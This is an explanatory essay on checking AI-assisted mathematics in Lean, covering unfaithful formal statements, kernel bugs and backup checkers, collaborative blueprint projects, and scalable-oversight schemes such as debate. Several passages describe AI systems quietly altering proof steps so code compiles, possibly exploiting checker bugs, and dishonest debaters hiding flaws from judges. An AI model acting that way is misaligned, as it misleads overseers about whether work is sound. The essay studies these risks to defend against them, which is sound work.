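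Sometimes people want to know whether the *written* proof is right, not just whether the theorem is true. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish finding some Lean proof of a correctly stated theorem from translating a text into Lean faithfully, step by step. An AI system that only has to produce code that compiles may quietly change a step that doesn't work. They show that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one, so it doesn't validate the written argument. They also prove that, in the worst case, removing the ambiguities from mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a program ever stops). We can't infer much about ordinary papers from this worst-case result, and their actual examples are more worrying. But none of this makes the formal theorem less true.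 Axiom learned about Walter's mistake because its agents followed the published proof closely, and a quite different proof might never have used the false claim.

Intermediate results also need careful checking when the work stops early. The code for Lech's conjecture proves an intermediate result, but nobody has proved the main theorem in Lean. The intermediate result is therefore the top statement, and it needs the same scrutiny as a main theorem. So does any lemma that someone takes from a finished project to use elsewhere.

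A person also needs to read an intermediate statement when it connects the work of two checkers. This happened in Flyspeck, a project on the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998 with a long text and three large pieces of computer code. In 2003, Hales announced that he would have the whole proof formally checked, and the project finished in 2014. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts the effort at about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of proof scripts.

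*A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) describes the work in progress, when the team was using three proof assistants and hoped to end up with everything in one. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) reports that the team got down to two, HOL Light and Isabelle. HOL Light checked a main theorem that reduces the conjecture to three heavy computations. One of these, a long enumeration of graphs, was in Isabelle. The team translated the statement of the enumeration's result into HOL Light so that the main theorem could assume it.

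Each program checked its own side, but neither could check whether the two versions of that statement meant the same thing. For instance, a sentence about all natural numbers can be true in a system where they start at 1 and false in one where they start at 0. A project entirely in Lean avoids this problem. Flyspeck depended on a translation, so a person had to read both versions, even though the statement was an intermediate step in the proof.

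### Reading Lean back into ordinary mathematics

Prove2Me builds its projects, which it calls missions, around a small core of statements for people to audit. The core contains the main theorem, the definitions it needs, and the milestones, which are the most important lemmas. The person who proposes a mission can have an agent draft these, but must confirm each statement with a separate click. A moderator then reviews the mission before it opens. After that, agents may add any number of lemmas without an audit.

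The argument about lemmas doesn't require the milestones, but Chen and colleagues include them for practical reasons. Without an agreed version of a lemma, several agents may formalize it in incompatible ways, and a flawed version can spoil every proof that builds on it.

Many people who propose missions can't read Lean. Prove2Me therefore gives each formal statement and its definitions to a separate AI agent that has not seen the original source, and asks it to translate them literally into ordinary mathematics. The proposer then compares this "read-back" with the source.

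One example is an Erdős problem about writing n! as a product of different numbers, all larger than n and at most M. With n = 3 and M = 6, the number 6 alone works, since 3! = 6. The leftover numbers, 4 and 5, have product 20, which is M!/(n!)². The formal statement is that a set with product n! exists exactly when a set with product M!/(n!)² exists. The read-back showed that the code does not require one set to be the leftovers from the other, and that it allows n to be 0. A person then has to decide whether these details matter. The missing requirement is harmless, because the leftovers from a set of either kind always form a set of the other kind. Someone who only skimmed the Lean code might not have noticed either detail.

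The agent must not see the source, because it might then describe the code's intended meaning instead of its actual one. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system with similar safeguards. It deletes AI-written comments from the Lean code because they could mislead the judge. Two checks then compare the code directly with the source, and two others are done blind, with different models in each pair.

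*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) tests faithfulness by having a model judge whether the formal statement implies the original and whether the original implies the formal statement. If both hold, the translation is faithful. If only the first holds, the formal statement is stronger than necessary, which is acceptable. By this test, Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem is merely too strong, since a proof of it would also prove the real theorem. The version with c smaller than a fails because it does not imply the real theorem. Neither result shows where the mistake is, so the system in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) links phrases in the source to parts of the Lean code and labels each link separately.

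The most alarming figure on how often proved statements are unfaithful comes from *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) wanted to use Lean to choose between a language model's answers to mathematical problems. One model, Qwen2.5-Math, wrote the answers, and another, Qwen2.5-Coder, translated them into Lean. Chen and colleagues cite the paper's audit as finding that only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful, so most of the proofs Lean accepted were proofs of something else. Both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the ones behind the Fermat and classification proofs. The figure is therefore a poor guide to those projects, but it does show how little a successful proof can reveal about whether the statement is faithful.

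At the other extreme, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *M2F*, had a human expert compare every textbook theorem in one of their tests with its source, and the expert did not need to change any statements. They still don't accept a model's approval as a substitute for the expert's, because the reviewing model may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the statement. Read-back can fail in the same way. If the agent misreads the code in the way its author did, the person will see two matching descriptions and approve.

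### When the kernel is wrong

Even a faithful statement is worth little if the kernel accepts invalid proofs. Benjamin Friedman, who wrote the Proofs and Prompts article, believes results that Lean has checked, but he calls this basically an appeal to authority. The kernel bug of July 2026 showed that this authority is fallible. It came to light after Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Kumar's proof had no `sorry` and the kernel accepted it, but only because the kernel did not fully check one unusual kind of definition. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it to Lean's developers, who quickly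 fixed the bug.

Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda, the separately written kernel that later rechecked the Fermat proof. The copy of nanoda was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which its developers had since fixed. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, took this as a reason to doubt the idea of a second checker. He compared the practice to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it has broken down too. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

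Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported a near-counterexample. An AI system specialized in cybersecurity had found several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. The bugs were found by deliberate search, and nobody had relied on a proof that used them. But they show that the two programs usually fail in different places, which is the reason for having both.

Lean has since added four more kernels and a single command that runs them all, as de Moura (2026) announced in October in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under close supervision from Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked it. This is slightly circular, but a mistake in the official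 kernel would now matter only if it had made the kernel wrongly accept that particular proof. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also have bugs, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm.

When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people used con-leche to check it, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). Breitner counts 36 checkers for Lean proofs. He has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, so the danger that an agent will cheat because cheating is easier than proving remains theoretical.

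Size may be a more immediate problem. With eight threads, con-leche checks all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in around 100 seconds. But de Moura warns that the current way of exporting a proof to outside kernels does not scale to the largest new projects. One of his examples has over 50 million lines, close to Axiom's 43.1 million. Lean users are already proposing libraries of over a billion lines.

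## Where the projects stalled and who supplied the key ideas

The table compares the main projects by where the proof came from, who divided it and what delayed the work. Most of its node counts come from Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), who collected 53 blueprint graphs from public Lean projects to train a program that finds useful lemmas. The table also includes a project on Carleson's theorem about Fourier series. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (Becker, de Frutos-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) describes that project.

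| Project | Source of the proof | Who drew the graph | Nodes | Workers | Time | Main stall | Who got past it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | Scholze and Clausen | Commelin, mostly as he went | 112 | 18 people | 19 months | Advanced algebra missing from Mathlib | Commelin and Topaz, with volunteers |
| PFR, exponent 12 | Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao | Tao | 218, with later extensions | About 30 people | 22 days | "Obvious" facts about independent variables | Volunteers who knew Mathlib |
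| Equational Theories | The contributors and their programs | Nobody, as the questions were already separate | 214, for harder arguments | More than 50 people | 201 days | About two dozen refutations | A few mathematicians, then several people writing Lean |
| Carleson's theorem | A new paper generalizing it | The paper's authors | 179 | 28 people | 13 months | Little harmonic analysis in Mathlib | Mainly 14 core contributors |
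| Strong prime number theorem | Older literature | People, with some help from a language model | 525 in the volunteers' wider project | Gauss, using some volunteers' code | 3 weeks | Steps too large or wrongly translated | People who revised the blueprint |
| Sphere packing, dimension 8 | Viazovska | Viazovska, Hariharan and colleagues | 139 | Volunteers, then Gauss | 23 months, the last 5 days by Gauss | Moving a path of integration | Gauss |
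| Fermat, Imperial College | Wiles and others, by a route of Taylor's | Buzzard | 239 in eleven chapters | Buzzard and volunteers | Since 2024, unfinished | Objects missing from Mathlib | In progress |
| Fermat, Anthropic | Older literature | Claude agents | 29,511 | Dozens of agents | 11 days | Agents lost track of the project in earlier attempts | People, by moving the agents to Prove2Me |
| Finite simple groups | About 100 mathematicians | Axiom and its agents | 100 milestones | Dozens of agents and 31 people | 24 days | A false claim in a 1986 paper | Axiom, with Lyons and Solomon |

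The node counts are a poor measure of project size. Tao gave even trivial corollaries in the PFR project their own nodes, while Axiom's proof has about 20,000 declarations per milestone.

### The proof, the division and the repair

These projects need key ideas for finding the proof, dividing it into nodes, and deciding what to change when a node fails.

Experts had found the proof beforehand in every project in the table except Equational Theories. There, programs answered most of the questions, and a few mathematicians found many of the hardest refutations. Bolan and colleagues compare it to the Busy Beaver Challenge, in which another online group analysed about 180 million simple computing machines and proved that a five-state machine that eventually stops can run for at most 47,176,870 steps. Both problems came in millions of separate pieces, so nobody needed a single idea to solve them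 all. The table doesn't show that only experts can supply a proof, because most of these projects didn't test whether a crowd could, and AI systems have also begun to find proofs of famous conjectures.

In the projects that people ran, one or two experts usually also divided up most of the proof. The blueprints' version histories are consistent with this. *How to (actually) prove it* shows the Carleson graph growing at first in a few sudden bursts, in each of which one researcher seems to have stated many theorems at once. The graph of Buzzard's Fermat project was in disconnected parts for most of its recorded history, apparently because the people writing it were still working out how to break down the proof. Volunteers split some nodes, but usually within someone else's plan.

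The clearest counterexample is Anthropic's Fermat proof, in which Claude agents wrote every statement below the theorem, although they took the main steps from a 1995 exposition by three number theorists. Machines can therefore divide a very long proof when the literature explains it well. There is less evidence that they can do so without being given a proof. Goedel-Architect, for instance, repeatedly failed on nine competition problems until it received proofs in ordinary language.

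Many more people supplied ideas for repairs. Volunteers in the PFR project supplied missing hypotheses, and one of LeanMarathon's agents repaired a gap in a published proof. But some repairs required knowing what a statement was for. Commelin could redefine the equalizer in the Liquid Tensor Experiment because he knew which constants the next theorem needed, and Axiom turned to two specialists when a key step in the classification failed. So crowds and machines have been good at repairs within a node, but someone who knew the plan has more often made the repairs that affect several nodes. Gauss is a partial exception. It supplied the missing argument about paths for sphere packing, although the volunteers had already worked out what that argument had to prove.

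### Who writes the code and who changes the plan

Line counts are a poor measure of who had the ideas, since Tao wrote most of the PFR plan but very little of its code. Head counts also don't show how unevenly people share the work. Becker and colleagues count 75 contributors to the volunteers' prime number theorem project, 22 authors for Flyspeck and 15 for a 2013 proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem about finite groups. Carleson's theorem had a fairly broad core of 14 people who each formalized a significant part. Another 14 made smaller contributions, such as corrections to the blueprint or ideas for the Lean code. By contrast, Tao credited one person, Gouëzel, with the work that brought the PFR exponent down to 9 in Lean.

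In *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) compared where people and AI agents choose to work. They replayed the histories of nine human projects in Lean. At each recorded change, they gave an agent the code as it stood just before, told it to "take the next step", and compared its changes with the human contributor's. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2.

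When people modified a definition or theorem, it contained a `sorry` 19% of the time, compared with 59% to 92% for the agents. The agents also tended to work near the top or bottom of the dependency graph, while people did more in the densely connected middle. People made smaller changes, and 62% of them affected an item connected to another they changed at the same time, compared with 18% to 31% of the agents' changes. The biggest difference was in deletion, with people removing 4,913 items and no agent removing more than 618.

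Gyevnár and DeDeo point out that someone may leave a `sorry` as part of a plan, postponing the proof until another result is ready or the shape of the argument is clear. The agents mostly treated it as a request for help. This suggests that, without direction, these models fill gaps more readily than they reorganize a project.

The test probably exaggerates the difference, though. Each agent took a single step in someone else's project, so it had little reason to begin a reorganization that would take several. The Claude agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem had their own graph and rewired it partway through.

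### When a crowd looks for the proof

In the Polymath projects, which began in 2009, mathematicians worked together in blog comments to find new proofs, and no program checked what they wrote. Timothy Gowers started the first one, Polymath1, to find a more elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. According to the theorem, if a noughts-and-crosses board has enough dimensions, nobody can fill even a small fixed share of its cells without completing a line. The known proof used difficult methods from another part of mathematics.

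The rules discouraged people from working alone for long without reporting back, according to Varshney (2012), in *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History*. After about six weeks, Gowers announced that the participants had a convincing outline. Writing up the result took closer to six months, according to *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014), which was published under the participants' collective pen name, D. H. J. Polymath.

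Cranshaw and Kittur (2011), in *The polymath project*, studied who made the important contributions. They had 1,228 comments from 39 contributors, according to Aron (2011), in *How to build the global mathematics brain*. *Using crowdsourced mathematics to understand mathematical practice* (Pease, Martin and colleagues, 2020) explains their method. Cranshaw and Kittur graphed which comments referred to which, and used the project's own timeline to identify milestones in the proof. They counted a comment as important if it was a milestone or helped towards one, prompted many replies, or linked other contributions in a useful way. They estimated each person's seniority from citation counts.

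A small share of participants wrote most of the comments. Gowers and Tao wrote the most, and their comments were among the most important. But some people who commented only a few times had a large effect on the proof, and Cranshaw and Kittur found that almost everyone contributed something influential. Seniority was not correlated with how much people wrote or how important their comments were. Jason Dyer, a mathematics teacher in Arizona, couldn't follow all the advanced arguments, so he worked on a puzzle about removing coins from a triangular grid. The puzzle wasn't related to the theorem in the way people expected, but Aron reports that exploring it led Dyer to a significant contribution.

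The study's measure of importance has weaknesses. Participants wrote the timeline themselves, and a comment by a famous mathematician may attract replies because of who wrote it. Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL* called the project "a bit of a disappointment" because it came down to six people, all professional mathematicians. The study and the article are compatible if a few people did most of the work and others occasionally supplied something those few lacked.

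Later research supports this account. Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues (2021), in *A collaborative path to scientific discovery*, analysed five Polymath projects that led to publications. In four of them, the most active 10% of participants wrote about 80% of the posts. Sometimes a single post by an occasional participant changed the direction of the discussion, at least judging by whether later posts reused its mathematical terms. Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, in *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, compared the research projects with smaller ones that used the same format to solve olympiad problems. A few people dominated the research projects more than the olympiad ones, perhaps because fewer participants could contribute to the harder problems.

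Polymath8 started from a 2013 proof by Yitang Zhang, working alone, that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes differ by at most 70 million. The participants wanted to understand his argument and lower that number. After about three months of intense work, they had reached 4,680. James Maynard then independently found a simpler method that gave 600. He joined the project, which combined his method with its earlier results and lowered the bound to 246. The project greatly improved the results of both methods, but Zhang and Maynard had each made their breakthrough outside it.

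The work in Polymath8 divided unusually well. One group looked for the narrowest patterns of a given number of integers, such as (0, 2, 6), which has three. A pattern is unsuitable if adding an integer n to each of its members always produces a multiple of some fixed prime. For example, (0, 2, 4) is unsuitable because one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always divisible by 3. Zhang showed that for any suitable pattern of 3.5 million integers, infinitely many values of n produce at least two primes, so the gap between them is at most the width of the pattern. When another group reduced the 3.5 million to 34,429, the group working on patterns could turn this into a bound of about 390,000 on the gap without knowing how the reduction worked. Eventually there were five groups, which Tao compares in Polymath to a factory production line.

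Cranshaw and Kittur found that attempts in Polymath1 to work in parallel on parts of the same problem had mostly failed. Participants did work in parallel at a larger scale, with Tao leading calculations for small dimensions while Gowers led the general proof. Participants in Polymath1 mostly had half-formed ideas to pass on, whereas the groups in Polymath8 could pass each other numbers. After every hundred comments or so, Gowers or Tao summarized the discussion and turned loose suggestions into mathematical statements. A blueprint's author does roughly the same thing, but usually has a proof to work from.

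### What held up the work

The projects stalled for four reasons: missing definitions and background theory, false or vague statements, nodes that contain the whole difficulty, and poor coordination. The first three can look the same in the code, because each leaves a `sorry` that nobody can remove.

Missing background theory caused many of the longest delays. Building it took up much of the second year of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, and gaps in it still slow Buzzard's project. Becker and colleagues intend about 9,600 of their 35,600 lines for Mathlib, so more than a quarter of the Carleson code should be useful beyond that theorem. Many people can build background theory at once, but only after someone has chosen the definitions. *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* (2025) describes writing several key definitions and statements early because contributors' code wouldn't fit together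 if they expressed the same concept differently. Agents get stuck too, as LeanMarathon's did when they needed number theory that Mathlib lacked.

False and vague statements were common, but people usually repaired them quickly, as with the missing hypothesis in the Liquid Tensor Experiment. The Brownian motion team changed several definitions, corrected constants and added a lemma to close a small gap in the blueprint. Vagueness can take more work to avoid. Experts in harmonic analysis leave out routine arguments that many volunteers can't reconstruct, so the Carleson paper has a second, much more detailed version, written as a blueprint. Repair is slow when the false statement comes from the literature and later results depend on it, as Axiom found with the classification.

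A node may also be true, clearly stated and nearly as hard as the original problem. The refutation of the implication from law 1729 to law 817 took months for this reason. AI provers can create such nodes themselves by restating a theorem as a lemma. Extra workers may help by trying more approaches, but the work can't progress until someone has the key idea. Pease and colleagues similarly say that the unsuccessful Polymath projects failed because nobody found the necessary breakthrough, not because of the format.

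Coordination problems usually grow with the number of workers, as they did early in the Equational Theories Project and in Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem. According to *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), a project formalizing a result in quantum computing merged 1,790 sets of changes in 110 days, or about 16 a day, a pace human reviewers would struggle to sustain.

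Better tools and more workers can do a lot to improve coordination and fill in missing theory, and Lean helps expose false statements. But none of this guarantees progress on a node that contains the whole difficulty, and even an experienced planner may not recognize such a node in advance.

### Blueprints that stopped

Eight of the nine projects in the table reached their main goal, but this probably makes the method look more reliable than it is, because people tend to write about projects that finish. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of Lean projects, includes only completed ones in its count of 211, so it doesn't show how many were abandoned. People wrote the proofs in 70 of the 211, AI wrote them in 102, and the other 39 are mixed.

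The collection by Chen, Jiang and colleagues is more useful here because it includes unfinished blueprints. Its 53 graphs have 3,805 nodes and 4,651 arrows, and 72% of the nodes are formalized. Half the graphs have 35 nodes or fewer, and the seven largest contain just over half the nodes.

The paper puts the formalized share of each graph between 29% and 100%, but its list has five graphs below that range, including two with no formalized nodes. One blueprint has 49 nodes, of which two are formalized. Another has 35 nodes, one of them formalized, and no arrows. These projects may have been abandoned or only just begun. The counts come from a single snapshot of each project, so they don't show which.

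A high share of formalized nodes doesn't mean that a project is finished, either. Of the 14 graphs with every node formalized, six are chapters of Buzzard's Fermat blueprint, which appears in the collection as eleven separate projects. Conversely, only 68% of the nodes in the Equational Theories blueprint are formalized, although the contributors answered every question they set out to answer.

The collection also leaves out graphs with too many missing formal statements or too few dependencies. That makes sense for training a program, but it would often exclude plans that people gave up on early, so the 72% is probably too high for blueprints in general.

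A few of the stalls have known causes. In the first version of LeanMarathon, the agent that repaired the plan had no access to the original paper, and the extension of PFR to other groups slowed after the contributors left. But most of these accounts come from teams that had succeeded at something else, and someone who gives up on a first blueprint has little reason to publish an explanation, so the accounts may not be typical.

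The Polymath projects have a clearer record of failure because the discussions were public from the start. Gargiulo and colleagues write that fifteen more projects followed the first, and that six of them led to a peer-reviewed paper under the collective name. Participants writing under that name recall that several projects began with as much activity as the successful ones, then ran into obstacles that seemed insurmountable, and too few people stayed interested. Even so, one stalled project, on the hottest and coldest points of a heated triangle, produced some ideas that other researchers later used in their own paper.

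## Splitting reasoning when no program can check the pieces

Lean can check an argument only after someone has written every step in its language, and most reasoning isn't exact enough for that. No program can check whether an AI system has read the evidence on a drug correctly, and a person who wants to know may not have time to repeat the work. Scalable oversight refers to methods of judging AI work that is too long or too hard for people to check directly. Several of these methods split the work into pieces, as a blueprint does. They depend on the factored cognition hypothesis, which is that many workers can answer a hard question together even if each sees only a small part of it.

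In formal mathematics, proving all the pieces proves the theorem, because the checker accepts only valid proofs and a statement means the same thing wherever it appears. Elsewhere, the checker is a person or a language model, both of which make mistakes, and a reader may understand a sentence differently depending on whether they have seen the page around it.

### Iterated amplification

The interest in factored cognition comes largely from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In 2018 he, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei published a plan for training AI called iterated amplification. It repeats three steps:

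1. A person answers questions with the help of several copies of an AI model, each of which answers one smaller question.
2. Developers train a new model to give the same answers without the person or the other copies.
3. The person goes back to step 1 with copies of the new model.

If the person splits every question into ten, the model from the fifth round stands in for a tree with 100,000 small questions at the bottom. Developers can collect many examples of ten-minute work but hardly any of ten-year work, so they would like to build long tasks out of short ones. They also need the result to be about as capable as AI trained in other ways, or people will use the other AI. Factored cognition matters for capability because a system built from small pieces can't do work that doesn't split.

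Ought (2018), a research organization, set out to test the hypothesis with workers "who don't know the big picture". Its first experiments used people, so they could show where splitting fails without anyone training a model.

### Ten minutes per person

Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, describe an experiment from the autumn of 2018 in which 103 volunteer programmers tried to solve problems in relay. Each player had ten minutes on a problem from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, then passed the notes and code to someone who had not seen them. The website could check the final answer, but nothing checked the intermediate steps. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The players started 40 problems and solved four.

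This is weak evidence against the hypothesis. The players worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and 15 of the 40 relays had five players or fewer. Many relays therefore stopped before one person working alone would have finished. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than people working alone, and they made no rigorous comparison.

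One relay participant recalls making the most progress when the notes listed a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which took ten minutes and required no knowledge of the rest of the problem. At other times the participant inherited a ten-page document and spent the whole turn reading it. The longest relay had 41 players and failed, probably in part because one wrong line of code survived to the end. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and the program, and ten minutes wasn't enough. In a Lean project, a lemma that nobody could prove would probably have shown the players where to look.

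### Judging an argument one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tried something closer to a blueprint. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. Either way, the expert then argued for the claim, using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that might undermine the argument.

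Each judge saw a single step, such as the inference from quotations to a subclaim, and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. It collected 2,722 judgments on 49 claims and compared three versions of each argument.

| What the judges had | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims accepted (of 25) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 | 0 | 55% |
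| The claim and quotations | 9 | 2 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 | 1 | 69% |

These figures overstate how well the method worked, because Ought chose a rule for combining judgments separately for each row, after seeing the results. Under another rule, 40% of the claims that passed were false. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and the data don't show whether adding subclaims helped.

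Some of the mistakes would be hard to prevent with better judges. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which suggests teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults. The signs of this, such as a mention that one of them had finished college, were scattered through the review and didn't fit into a short quotation.

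In Lean, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when we add more, so Bo's proof about primes stays valid whatever else is in the file. But in ordinary reasoning, a piece of evidence may strongly support a claim by itself and not support it at all in context, so a judge who sees only that piece can reason well and still be wrong.

Evans presented the experiment as a way to learn whether iterated amplification and related methods could work. But the arguments had only about four steps each, and iterated amplification would use far larger trees.

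### A flaw that neither side can find

In debate, another method of scalable oversight, two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. One splits its answer into subclaims, the other chooses a subclaim to dispute, and they repeat this until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dispute over a large change to a program, which might narrow to the question of which version of a library is in use. The judge can look that up without reading the program. Unlike Lean, which checks every step of a proof, the judge checks only one path through the tree of subclaims.

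This works if the critic knows where the flaw is. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often make an argument whose flaw neither side can find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose a debater falsely claims that 8,633 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a divisor between 2 and its square root, which is just under 93. The debater offers three subclaims: that 8,633 has no divisor from 2 to 31, none from 32 to 61, and none from 62 to 92. The last is false, since 8,633 is 89 × 97, and a critic would quickly notice. But for a number with many hundreds of digits, fast tests can show that it isn't prime without finding a divisor, and there is no publicly known fast way for an ordinary computer to find one. Both debaters can then be sure that one of the subclaims is false, but neither can tell which. If the dishonest debater offers ten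 ranges in each of five rounds, a critic who guesses each time has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching the flaw.

Barnes and Christiano saw the same thing when people debated physics problems. The dishonest arguments were hard to tell from honest ones. Both can be long, both can fail because of one bad step, and nearly every step the judge looks at is correct. Iterated amplification has a similar problem, because the person may split a question into smaller ones that the model can't answer.

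Lean avoids the problem because whoever makes a claim has to prove every subclaim. Debate takes much less work because it relies on the critic to find the flaw, but a flawed argument can win if the critic misses it.

### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose new rules under which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI system, Alice, is the prover, and the other, Bob, is the estimator.

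1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes, and Alice earns a small reward that is larger on average when he gives her answer a higher probability.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low, or declines to bet. She then splits the question into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
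4. If these probabilities imply that his earlier one was wrong in the direction Alice bet on, she gains points from him. If they imply the opposite, she loses points to him.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it, with higher stakes each time.
6. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten subclaims is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can consistently say that each is 90% likely to be true, that exactly one is false, and that Alice's answer is therefore wrong. Alice picks one subclaim and bets that 90% is too low. If a human then judges it, she gains 0.1 if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average she breaks even, because she gains 0.1 nine times for every time she loses 0.9. She could expect to profit only if she knew more than Bob about where the flaw is.

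An honest Alice must also be able to win. If Bob is wrong about her answer, she can follow his errors down the tree until he contradicts himself or a human contradicts him, and her gains make up for her earlier losses because the stakes rise. But Bob might spread one large error over many subclaims, so that none of his probabilities is far enough off for her to gain much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong.

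They give an example in which two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together, so ρ is 4. A proof that needs all of its 100 lemmas is much less stable. Even if each lemma has only a 1% chance of being false, there could always be one false lemma, a different one each time. The proof would then always fail, so ρ is 100.

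Under these rules, Alice can lose with a correct argument if it isn't stable enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the rules provide no way to tell such an argument from an incorrect one with the same structure. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the new method for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. This division seems sensible, since Lean is most useful where one wrong step would invalidate the whole argument.

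Their main theorem says that a good enough Bob exists and needs computing power comparable to Alice's, provided she offers only a few subclaims at a time. The procedure they use to construct him can't run in practice because it needs the true answers. They leave it to later experiments to test whether ordinary training would produce such a Bob. An earlier preprint's definition of stability caused a mistake in the main theorem, which three of the authors later found and corrected.

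### What a fallible checker costs

Even a reliable checker may not be reliable enough for a long argument. EleutherAI, a research group, saw this when it tested GPT-3, an early language model, on arithmetic with nested brackets. On the simplest problems, the model was right 66% of the time when it worked in steps and 15% when it answered directly. With three levels of nesting, its accuracy when working in steps fell to 17%. Splitting the problem helped at every depth, but each extra step gave the model another chance to make a mistake.

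The same happens with much better systems and much longer arguments. *Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system for research mathematics whose largest run accepted 3,157 statements as proved. If each statement had an independent 0.1% chance of being false, the chance that all of them were true would be 0.999³¹⁵⁷, or about 4%. Only 664 of the statements support the final theorem, and the chance that all 664 were true would be about 51%. Raising that chance to 99% would require an error rate of about one in 66,000. The theorem could still be true if one of its supporting statements were false, but the argument would not prove it.

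Checking twice helps a great deal if the checks are independent. Suppose workers submit one wrong proof for every ten correct ones, and a checker accepts all the correct proofs and one in 100 of the wrong ones. About one accepted proof in 1,000 is wrong. A second, independent check of the same quality reduces this to one in 100,000 and raises the chance that all 664 are right from 51% to 99%.

But suppose half of the wrong proofs that pass the first check contain a kind of mistake the checker never detects. Then the chance reaches only about 72%, no matter how many times it checks. Lean users recheck proofs with separately written kernels for the same reason.

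### A million moves, decided by vote

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to get a small language model to complete a very long task, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. A player must move the stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. For each move, a new call gave GPT-4.1 mini the current position, the previous move and a strategy, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position.

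The system asked for each move repeatedly until one answer led every other by three votes. To see why so small a lead is enough, suppose the model is right with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins has three more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, which is less likely by a factor of (p/(1 − p))³. This holds for every such sequence, so the odds in favour of the right answer are (p/(1 − p))³ to 1. The table applies this result to an error rate of one in 1,000, roughly the model's rate on short answers.

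| Lead needed | Chance that a given move is wrong | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 votes | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The system solved the puzzle without a wrong move. But the calculation assumes that every move is equally easy, and a few were harder. In a trial on 10,000 random moves, two runs of the model never got the same move wrong. Over the full million moves, when the system counted very long or badly formatted answers, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than chance would predict. Such answers often came from confused reasoning, and throwing them away removed some of the shared mistakes, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

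Voting lowers accuracy if the model is usually wrong about a step. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins 23% of the time.

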